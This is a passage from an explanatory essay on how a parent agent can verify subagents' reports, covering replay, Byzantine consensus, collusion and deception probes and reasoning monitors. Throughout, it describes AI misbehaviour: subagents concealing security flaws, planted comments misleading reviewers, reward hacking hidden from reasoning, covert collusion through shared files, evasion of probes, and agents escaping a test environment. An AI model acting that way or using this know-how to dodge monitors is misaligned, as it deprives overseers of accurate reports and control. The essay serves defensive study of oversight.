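The method makes strong demands on the job:

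1. Both workers must start from the same state and follow the same sequence of steps.
2. Each step must be deterministic, even on different machines.
3. The hashed state must include everything that later steps depend on.
4. P must be able to carry out any single step.
5. At least one worker must be honest. If both give the same wrong answer, P won't notice a dispute.

A's job can meet these demands. If each of the 412 tests is one step and two workers report different totals, P needs at most nine comparisons and one rerun to find out which of them got a test wrong, provided that the tests are deterministic. B's security review can't meet them, because two honest reviewers will probably word their first notes differently, and bisection would find only that harmless difference. P also couldn't check a step such as "decide whether this function is safe" by carrying it out, because that is the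 judgement it delegated to B.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to the calculations inside a neural network. When workers disagree about a training run, the protocol finds the training step where they diverge, then the single mathematical operation within it. Checking that operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

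Honest workers' results must match bit for bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that always performs additions in the same order. It increased the time a one-billion-parameter Llama model took to produce its output by 58% on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and by 218% on the smaller T4. The software so far works only on single GPUs, while large models run on many. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts differences between workers' results within thresholds calibrated for each operation. This lets honest workers on different hardware pass, but also lets a dishonest worker cheat slightly if the differences stay within the thresholds.

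### Why a deceptive model passes

Replaying a subagent's work can't expose deception that comes from the subagent's own model. Suppose B's model detects a security flaw and omits it from the report. If P replays the work exactly, with the same weights, inputs and seed, the reference copy also detects the flaw and omits it, so every token matches.

Accountable virtual machines have the same limit, since an audit passes if the reference software contains the bug that caused the problem. Rinberg and colleagues likewise note that their check can catch a compromised server that hides stolen weights in a model's replies, but does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

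Replay shows that the claimed model produced the output from the recorded inputs. Its value therefore depends on what caused the bad report:

| Cause | Result of an accurate replay |
|---|---|
| B's model overlooked the flaw | Match |
| B's model noticed the flaw and concealed it | Match |
| A planted comment told B that the module was already approved | Match, with the comment among the recorded inputs |
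| The provider ran a cheaper model | Mismatch, given enough tokens |
| Somebody rewrote B's report after the model finished | Mismatch if the change is large enough |

Rerunning B with other seeds would show whether it always omits the flaw, but a model that can't recognise the flaw would always omit it too. Using a different model as the reference doesn't solve the problem either, because two honest models can disagree.

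When B's report is wrong, a match still helps P narrow down the cause. P has little reason to blame the provider or suspect that somebody rewrote the report, so it can look at B's instructions, the material B read, and the model itself.

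## Comparing the reports of several subagents

P can ask two more subagents, D and E, to review the same sixty files as B. If B reports no flaws and D reports that one line of payments.py accepts unchecked input, at least one of them is wrong, and P knows which line to check. Comparing reports in this way can reveal a flaw that B's model conceals, whereas replaying B's review can't, because the reference copy conceals it too.

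This contradiction doesn't show whether B overlooked the flaw, B concealed it, or D invented it. P could settle a dispute about a deterministic job, such as A's tests, by bisection, but in a security review someone competent has to examine the disputed line.

### How many subagents P needs

The number depends on what P wants to do with the reports. If up to *f* subagents may be faulty, the thresholds are:

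| P's aim | Subagents needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a report is wrong | *f* + 1 | At least one subagent does the job correctly, and its report visibly contradicts the false ones |
| Outvote the false reports | 2*f* + 1 | P collects the reports itself, all the correct ones arrive by a deadline, and they give the same answer |
| Have the subagents agree among themselves | 3*f* + 1 | Correct subagents can settle on identical answers, but messages may take arbitrarily long |

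The first threshold, one correct checker, is enough for Haeberlen and colleagues because that checker holds evidence, such as a log that fails a replay. It gives less assurance here, because D has only an opinion about the code unless it can demonstrate the flaw with a working attack.

The last threshold means that fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that if a third or more were faulty, they could split the correct agents into two groups that settle on conflicting answers. Suppose B, D and E have to agree on whether to ship, and E is faulty. Any two of them must be able to decide without the third, because it may never reply. E tells B "ship" and D "don't ship" while B and D's messages to each other are still on their way. If B already favoured shipping and D didn't, each now has a second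 vote for its own answer, and they settle on opposite answers.

If at most one of four agents is faulty, requiring three matching votes for a decision prevents conflicting decisions. Any two groups of three share at least two agents, so at least one correct agent belongs to both, and it won't vote for two different answers.

P usually avoids this problem because the subagents report to P and don't have to agree with each other. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system that likewise needs only an honest majority, provided that message delays have a known limit. Several workers answer the same question without communicating. Evaluators then score each answer on five criteria and combine their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median.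 If three honest evaluators give an answer 78, 80 and 82 points and two colluding ones give it 0, the average is 48, but the median is 78.

### The scout experiment

P can learn more from contradictions if it uses the same subagents repeatedly. In Anthropic's scout experiment, a listener agent made a series of decisions based on the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

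Anthropic compared the listener's decisions with those of two simple rules. One rule trusts every scout and averages the reports. The other excludes the liar as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. For example, if scout 1 says that the north road is fast and scout 2 says that it is slow, either could be lying. If scout 1 later contradicts scout 3 about a bridge, scout 1 must be the liar, because otherwise scouts 2 and 3 would both be liars, and there is only one.

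In each of four scenarios, newer models came closer than older ones to the accuracy of a listener that knows who is lying.

P's harness could apply the exclusion rule without a language model, so exclusion would not depend on a parent that might believe false reports or ignore a contradiction it had noticed. However, the rule works only because there is exactly one liar and the honest scouts never make mistakes. If scouts 2 and 3 coordinated their lies, the rule would exclude scout 1. Real subagents make honest errors, so P would need more than two contradictions before excluding one, and a single release check may not produce that many.

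P can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a lone subagent that is right. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each fact that showed the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

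P therefore shouldn't decide by majority vote whether a security flaw exists. If D describes a flaw that B and E don't mention, D's claim is specific enough to check, and their silence is weak evidence against it because even a thorough search misses things. Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities, first with agents working independently, which found 21, and also with a coordinated team of 45 agents. The team used about four times as many tokens and found 266, but missed nine of the 21.

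### Six faulty agents out of seven, or one out of nine

Two studies of Byzantine faults in groups of language-model agents seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct answers from groups in which six of the seven agents were "malicious", although the classical limit for a group of seven is two. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that adding a single malicious agent to eight honest ones made agreement collapse.

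Zheng and colleagues' method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, agents state their own confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In another, a small classifier uses each model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer is right.

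With the classifier, the group's final answer was right on all ten school maths problems and all ten safety questions, even though only one of the seven agents was right at the start. This held for every network shape tested, but in a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer.

But the "malicious" agents were weaker models following the same protocol, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, and weren't lying. Some of them still did quite well, though the researchers had picked questions that weaker models tend to get wrong. In one maths test using stated confidence, 70% of all the agents' answers were right before they communicated, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. They did much worse on the safety questions, where the group got 20–40% of its final answers right with stated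 confidence.

In a different kind of task, set by Berdoz and colleagues, each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and all of them had to agree on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. No number was better than any other. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Just telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

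Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four agents with instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. These agents couldn't equivocate, because everyone received the same message from them. The groups still often ran out of time before agreeing, though they rarely settled on an invalid number.

The results differ largely because the tasks differ in what an honest agent can check alone. An agent can check an answer to a maths problem by solving the problem again, but it can check a proposed number, such as 17, only against the other agents' messages, which a saboteur can influence. The studies also define success differently. Zheng and colleagues score the group's final answer, whereas Berdoz and colleagues require every honest agent to hold the same number. Both studies used fairly small or old models, so they provide little evidence about today's best ones.

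For P, the total from A's 412 tests is like the maths problem, while the question "Is this release good enough?" is more like the arbitrary number, unless P's rules define "good enough".

### Self-anchored consensus

A dishonest agent can also lie about its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with adversaries that always claimed complete certainty. In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries worked on competition maths problems from HMMT-25. The honest agents solved every problem when working alone. After they used CP-WBFT, the group's majority answer was right on only 10% of the problems. A classifier that reads a model's activations would probably be harder to fool, but P often has no access to them.

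Lee and colleagues' own method, self-anchored consensus, ignores stated confidence. Each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores their answers itself.
3. It discards up to *F* of the neighbours' answers, starting with the lowest score, but only if they score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer based on its own and the remaining ones, and scores that.

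The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. *F* is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any agent may have. If *F* is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it discards the answer that scored 0.2 and considers the other two neighbours' answers.

The network also needs enough connections that discarding messages can't break it into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues require it to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that in any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one agent has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. That agent can discard *F* messages and still have one from outside its group.

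On the HMMT-25 problems, the majority answer was right 93.3% of the time. The method prevented most of the damage, but the honest agents would still have done better alone. But on another maths benchmark of 500 problems, with smaller models and one adversary among seven agents, communication raised the accuracy of the weaker honest agents from 42–44% to 55–60%, and that of the stronger ones from 68% to 71–72%.

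With seven agents and six rounds, the method makes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once. It also depends on how well each agent judges answers, and an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. In a security review, a model that can't recognise a flaw may give a low score to the one report that describes it.

### Reports in different words

Before P can compare reports automatically, it needs a way to tell which ones agree. Xu and colleagues studied this with groups of ten agents, two of them malicious, that judged claims about the climate. Each agent gave a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient") and its reasons. An encoder, a small language model, turned each report into a vector, so that the vectors of reports with similar meanings should point in similar directions. Their protocol certified the reasoning as well as the verdict if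 at least five agents gave the same verdict and their vectors were within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central vector.

The malicious agents could give the same verdict as the honest ones but corrupt the reasoning. The encoder caught at most 8% of these attacks when the researchers set it to reject 5% of honest reports, because the honest reports varied too much. In a pilot with ten claims, P would have had to allow angles of up to 0.99 radians to keep 90% of the honest reports, but typical attacks differed by only 0.58–0.85 radians. A much simpler program, which compared each report's words with those that most of the other reports used, caught 38–80% of the attacks, depending on the type. An attacker could evade this program too by copying the other agents' vocabulary closely enough.

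Restricting the format made reports much easier to compare. In a small test with eight claims, the median angle for honest agents fell from 0.430 radians for ordinary prose to 0.020 for answers of at most six words, while the angle for attacks stayed at about 0.68. P can compare answers that short directly as text. P could therefore have B, D and E list every flaw by file, line and type, and put their explanations in a separate field.

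Counting verdicts can also certify a wrong one, as Xu and colleagues found in one test of their protocol. Five honest agents chose "insufficient" and three chose "support". Both malicious agents chose "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's tie-break rule favoured "support". Requiring a lead of one vote prevents this particular attack.

Only a lead of more than *f* votes guarantees that the winning verdict was the most common one among the honest agents. With two malicious agents and a lead of three, the winner would still be one vote ahead without their support. In the main test, requiring a lead of three reduced the share of claims that received a certified verdict from 90% to 72%.

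### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose B, D and E each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose they all run on the same model, and that model can't recognise 10% of flaws, perhaps because they involve an unfamiliar payment system. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall if it misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a flaw is now

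0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but together they miss about thirteen times as many flaws.

The 10% is invented, but it implies a realistic correlation of 0.44 between two reviewers' misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one sentence follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer.

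Kohli uses the average correlation φ̄ to estimate how many independent votes *k* models are worth:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄)

For the nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models.

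Using different developers' models hardly helped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. Kohli's test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it included many sentence pairs on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Errors in code review may also be less correlated than errors in classifying sentences.

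Copies of a single model can behave almost identically even when they have a lot of freedom. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, more than half the agents decided to build either a compiler or a ray tracer, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, where agents have different backgrounds and instructions.

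Adding a review by a different model can help, though perhaps only because that model is a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of 150 planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a strong model from another developer raised this to 56.7%, but that was not significantly better than using the strong model for both reviews.

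Giving the reviewers different evidence may matter more. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which different models voted on whether to approve risky proposals. They approved 62.9% when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. P could have B read the source code, D attack a running copy of the software, and E examine the scanner's output. A planted comment saying the security team has approved the module might then deceive B, but D would never see it. P should also keep the three from reading each other's reports or coordinating covertly, since D's report is a much weaker check on B's if D has read B's conclusion first.

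## Reading a subagent's reasoning and internal activity

P can't tell from the messages alone whether B overlooked a security flaw or noticed it and didn't report it, which is why B's silence is a non-observable fault. To find out, P needs to know what B's model worked out while reading the code. P can look for this in B's written reasoning, B's answers to questions after the job, or the activations of B's model.

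### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose B's reasoning includes "payments.py puts customer input straight into a database query", but its report lists no flaws. If the harness signed both texts, together they prove that B broke its instructions, just as B's working notes would. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to make its program misreport its own language left this kind of evidence. P can have another model compare the reasoning with the report. This doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require the full reasoning, and some providers return only a summary.

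Reasoning that mentions no flaw proves much less, because a model can do things it never writes about. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a measurement of this from a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

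According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But solutions with the characteristics of a hack became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

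If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

P doesn't normally train B, so rejecting one report leaves B's weights unchanged. The danger arises when a developer uses P's verdicts as training data. If P marks B down for writing "I'll leave this out", training can teach B to stop writing that sentence while still leaving the information out. Choosing prompts or models by how innocent the reasoning looks could have a similar effect, because it favours those that result in less being written down. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

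P can follow the same policy by using the reasoning only to decide what to check. If B's reasoning mentions a database query, P examines the query itself and rejects the release if it finds a flaw there. Some pressure to hide reasoning remains, because P will still catch a silent reviewer less often than one that writes everything down.

Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article about reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. If B used this technique to work out that a line was dangerous, its written reasoning might not show it.

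### Questions after the task

P can also ask B whether it noticed anything that it left out, which takes one more message and no special access. If B names a flaw, P can check the line, but a denial is only another unsupported statement from the same source. Smyth and colleagues' file reviews showed that agents don't often volunteer such admissions.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced an indirect method. After a suspected lie, the questioner asks a fixed list of unrelated questions, and a simple classifier predicts from the pattern of answers whether the model has just lied. This also works through an ordinary API. But the classifier depends on models answering differently after a lie, and P would have to test it again on whichever model B uses now.

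A developer can also train a model to confess. After doing its task, the model writes a separate account of where it fell short. The developer grades this account only for honesty and doesn't let it affect the task grade, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcut. The developer can grade the account only where it can find out what happened, so nobody knows how honest the model will be about things the developer never detected. An honest confession can also be wrong. If B has lost track of which files it opened, it may sincerely confirm that it read all sixty.

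### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The fingerprints that verify which model ran use the same numbers, but a probe tries to judge what the model was doing. In the simplest case, the activations at one layer form a list of numbers *h*, and the probe computes a weighted sum

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The developer collects honest and deceptive examples and chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the deceptive ones get higher scores. A score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer runs the probe on many honest examples and picks a threshold that only 1% of their scores exceed.

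Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong with this instruction but right without it. The probes received the question, the answer and some of the model's internal data, but not the instruction.

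With the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new statements. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and the average fell to 0.67. When the models lied by deliberately choosing a different answer from their usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more examples of the original kind of lie often slightly lowered performance on the new kinds. B's omission is even less like the training examples, because B may not have written any false sentences.

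In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers trained probes on true and false factual statements and tested them on ten collections of more realistic deception. They concluded that developers should build probes for particular kinds of deception. Model size also matters. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but more than 90% accurate on larger reasoning models.

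### Probes for collusion

Probes could also help when P compares several reviews, since B and D might have agreed to hide the same flaw. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent and combined the scores. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some members secretly steered the vote, then tested them on a blackjack game in which agents passed hidden signals about the cards. On each of four open models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the committee task, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

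One way of combining scores compares every possible group of suspects *C* with everybody else:

*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/(*n* − |*C*|))

Here *n* is the number of agents and |*C*| is the size of the group. Suppose B scores 3.0, D 2.8, E 0.2 and M 0.0. The group of B and D gets (2.9 − 0.1)/√(1/2 + 1/2) = 2.8. B alone gets about 1.7, and so does the group of B, D and E. The rule therefore selects B and D without requiring the number of colluding agents in advance.

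In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) use this rule and others, but they show that a probe may score highly by detecting an instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it, and Rose and colleagues' type of probe couldn't tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46).

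Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its honest examples. One of their tasks resembles B's, because a review board of agents decides whether to approve a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. Before any agent had voted, the probe caught 87% of the attempts to get the flawed code approved, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the committee task, it caught 86% and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the context and scored the same messages again, the AUROC for that separation fell to 0.61 on the committee task and 0.75 on code review.

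The same doubt applies to other probes whose deceptive examples come from a prompt telling the model to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets its probes as detecting intent, but they may partly detect the prompt.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful to P. If somebody planted a comment telling B to ignore the payments module, the probe might flag B even though P never saw the comment. But it might also flag B if B read the comment and disregarded it.

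Mohsin and Rahman isolated the decision to collude by giving agents identical prompts and letting each choose whether to join. They then trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. This setup is closer to B's case, since nobody told B to hide anything. On the committee task, the best version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More training examples didn't help.

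Thresholds also fail to carry over between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the stronger probe from one task to the other, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They could correct this with honest examples from the new task. The detection rate fell from 87% to 55% when agents knew about the monitor and had instructions to avoid it, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

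There is much less evidence on collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues found that agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 such episodes, so reading transcripts would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers' probes transferred only partly. In a different set of episodes, where agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89. P should therefore keep reading the messages even if it has a probe.

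### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is deceptive, and P has a detector that catches 95% of deceptive reports with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 reports, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest reports, which is 999. The probability that a flagged report is deceptive is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

About ten of every eleven alarms are false. The table shows the same calculation with other rates, including those of Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe on the committee task.

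| Detector | Deceptive reports caught | Honest reports flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| The same, but false alarms rise to 4% on a new task | 95 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| Decision probe at 1% false alarms (catches 45%) | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| Decision probe at 0.1% false alarms (catches 24%) | 24 | 100 | 19% |

If 1 report in 10 were deceptive, 91% of the alarms from the detector in the top row would be true. P seldom knows the real proportion of deceptive reports, so it can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be true, even when it knows the detector's error rates exactly.

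An alarm is still useful for choosing which reports to review again. With the detector in the top row, P could have the 1,094 flagged reports reviewed again instead of all 100,000, and would miss only five deceptive ones. A second alarm from an equally good detector would raise the probability of deception from 8.7% to about 90%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes are independent, which is probably not true of two probes trained on the same data.

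With signed evidence, by contrast, PeerReview's accuracy guarantee means that every exposure is true whether faults are common or rare, as long as the system's assumptions hold. Anyone can also check the signed messages that expose M in the third run, but to accept a probe score of 4.2 as evidence about B, they have to trust the probe, its training data and whoever ran it. P can reasonably ask for another review because of such a score, but shouldn't treat B as exposed.

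### Who can look inside

A laboratory that runs its own models can record their activations, and so can a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines. A parent agent that calls another company's model through an API normally can't. Mohsin and Rahman say that their probes don't work for systems built on closed models behind an API.

Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and private data as reasons for providers to refuse, and point out that outsiders can already use ordinary API access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Refusals can continue even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions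 agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

P may not need complete access. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on the familiar kind of lie, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probes' AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data partly made up for having no access to hidden layers. Probes without access reached 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts, compared with 0.92 for probes with access to one hidden layer and trained on only 100.

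A provider could also run the probe itself and send P only the score, which would protect the model's internals. P would then have to trust the provider about the score, the threshold and the model that produced the activations. If C's firm offers no such service, P can use only the text. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, classifiers that read only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, when tested on the kind of lie they had been trained on.

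## Tracing a failure through several levels of delegation

P exchanges messages only with M, so everything P learns about A, B and C passes through an agent that may be faulty. If P receives a false "all passed", A, M or both may be at fault. If A had delegated the tests to its own subagent, that subagent could also be at fault, and its report would pass through two agents before reaching P.

Errors also change form as they move up the hierarchy. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can set off a cascade of failures that hides where it started. In the release check, A invents a test result, M reports it as one line in a summary, and P treats that line as a reason to ship. When customers later complain, P's decision looks like the mistake.

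### What PeerReview promises about accomplices

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with their storage protocol. A client requests storage a second time without releasing what it already holds, which the protocol forbids. The server receives both requests but doesn't report the violation, which makes it a faulty accomplice. A second, correct client receives only the server's proper reply to its own request, so it can't discover the fault unless the server cooperates.

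PeerReview guarantees that if A sends a message that breaks the protocol, and the effects reach a correct agent, every correct agent will eventually expose some faulty accomplice of A or suspect it forever. The agent they expose or suspect may not be A itself.

If A breaks the protocol, what this promise gives P depends on whether M is also faulty. If M is correct, the accuracy guarantee protects it from exposure, even though it passed on the effects of A's fault. A is then the only faulty agent in the chain, so PeerReview has to catch A. If M is faulty too, exposing M alone satisfies the promise, and A may escape detection. Even in a chain of five faulty agents, catching any one of them satisfies the promise.

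This is still useful because, if P replaces M with a correct coordinator, A's next fault will affect an agent that has no reason to hide it.

### The sum of 23

The example of the impossible sum shows how P can do better. Two computers, F and H, each send a number from 1 to 10, and a third, the adder, reports their total as 23. The recipient knows only that at least one of the three is faulty.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use the number of suspects to measure how precisely the correct computers can locate a fault. The number here is three, and the best possible is one. At worst, the suspects include every computer outside the correct group, so the correct computers know only that a fault exists somewhere.

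Now suppose that F and H sign their numbers, and that the adder has to attach both signed messages to its total. Their framework assumes that anyone can still authenticate a signed message after another computer has forwarded it or included it in a message of its own. The recipient can therefore check the numbers without trusting the adder:

| What the adder attaches to "23" | Whom this exposes |
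|---|---|
| 18 from F and 5 from H | F, whose number is too high |
| 11 from F and 12 from H | F and H |
| 7 from F and 5 from H | The adder, because the total should be 12 |
| Nothing, or only one number | The adder, because it left out a required message |

In the top two rows, the adder computed its sum correctly. If the rules also require it to reject numbers above 10, it too is at fault in those rows for using such numbers.

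The signatures have to cover the round as well as the number. Otherwise the adder could attach a genuine message that F sent last week.

### Making M forward the originals

M's altered test report has the same structure. If M has to attach A's signed "3 failed", its own "all passed" will contradict the attachment. Leaving the attachment out also breaks the rules, so M's own message proves the violation either way.

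M could still claim that A never replied. A can refute this with M's signed acknowledgement, but only if A can reach P without going through M. The harness can make this possible, for example by copying every signed report somewhere P can read it.

Forwarding works only if M leaves the text unchanged. If M corrects even a typo in A's report, the signature no longer matches. M should therefore send its own summary alongside the originals instead of combining them.

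If each agent delegates to ten others over three levels, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 reports below P. P delegated partly to avoid reading everything, and its model doesn't have to read all of these. A program can check the signatures, compare the totals and look for missing reports, and P's model can read just M's summary and the list of mismatches. To save space, PeerReview also replaces any part of a message that the receiving software never examines with a fingerprint of that part. P could do the same with long attachments if the harness keeps the full text.

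A program can compare "3 failed" with "all passed", but it can't so easily tell whether M's paragraph fairly summarizes B's security review. To check that, P needs either reports in a fixed format or a model to compare the two texts, though the model may misjudge them.

### When neighbouring levels are both faulty

Suppose F sends 7 and H sends 5, but the adder reports 15 instead of 12. If F is willing to help, it signs a new message with the number 10, and F and the adder delete the old one. The recipient gets a 10, a 5 and a total of 15, all properly signed. It would have received the same messages if F had sent 10 in the first place, so the fault is non-observable.

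However, F and the adder can't justify 23 this way, because H's number is 5 and F would have to sign an 18, exposing itself. Neighbouring agents that collude can support any false account that correct agents could have produced, but no others.

In the release check, correct agents could have reported "412 passed", but if A and M are both faulty, A can sign the same report and M can forward it. More signatures from either agent won't help. Asking A directly would help if only M were faulty, but not if both are. P needs evidence from outside the pair. The test program's signed receipt provides it, since neither A nor M has the program's key. B's security review has no such receipt, so P could send the same files to a reviewer that doesn't report to M.

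### Channels outside the message log

Agents that share files, a code repository or a database can also influence each other without sending a message. Suppose B writes "payments module already reviewed" in a shared notes file, and D, a second reviewer, reads it and skips the module. The message log shows no messages between the two reviewers, so P treats their reports as independent.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that agents from more than one leading developer coordinated without permission in 2026, using shared environments that their developers had not intended for communication.

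P can treat the notes file as an agent that receives and sends messages. The harness records a fingerprint of the file's new contents after each write and the version an agent sees at each read. P can then trace the false statement from D's read back to B's write. This covers only the places the harness monitors, and agents can also pass information through things few people would think to log, such as file names. Giving each reviewer a separate copy of the code removes shared files as a channel, but it also stops the reviewers from sharing useful work.

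Reading each agent's record separately isn't enough either. Anderson cites research in which monitors that examined one agent at a time failed to detect a harmful job split into harmless-looking pieces. A program that joins the records of the whole tree is more likely to detect such a job.

### Blame from transcripts

Many systems have no signed messages, so a developer investigating a failure has only the transcripts. Researchers have tried to use language models to automate failure attribution, which means finding which agent and which step caused the problem.

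Who&When (2025), an early benchmark for tracing failures, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

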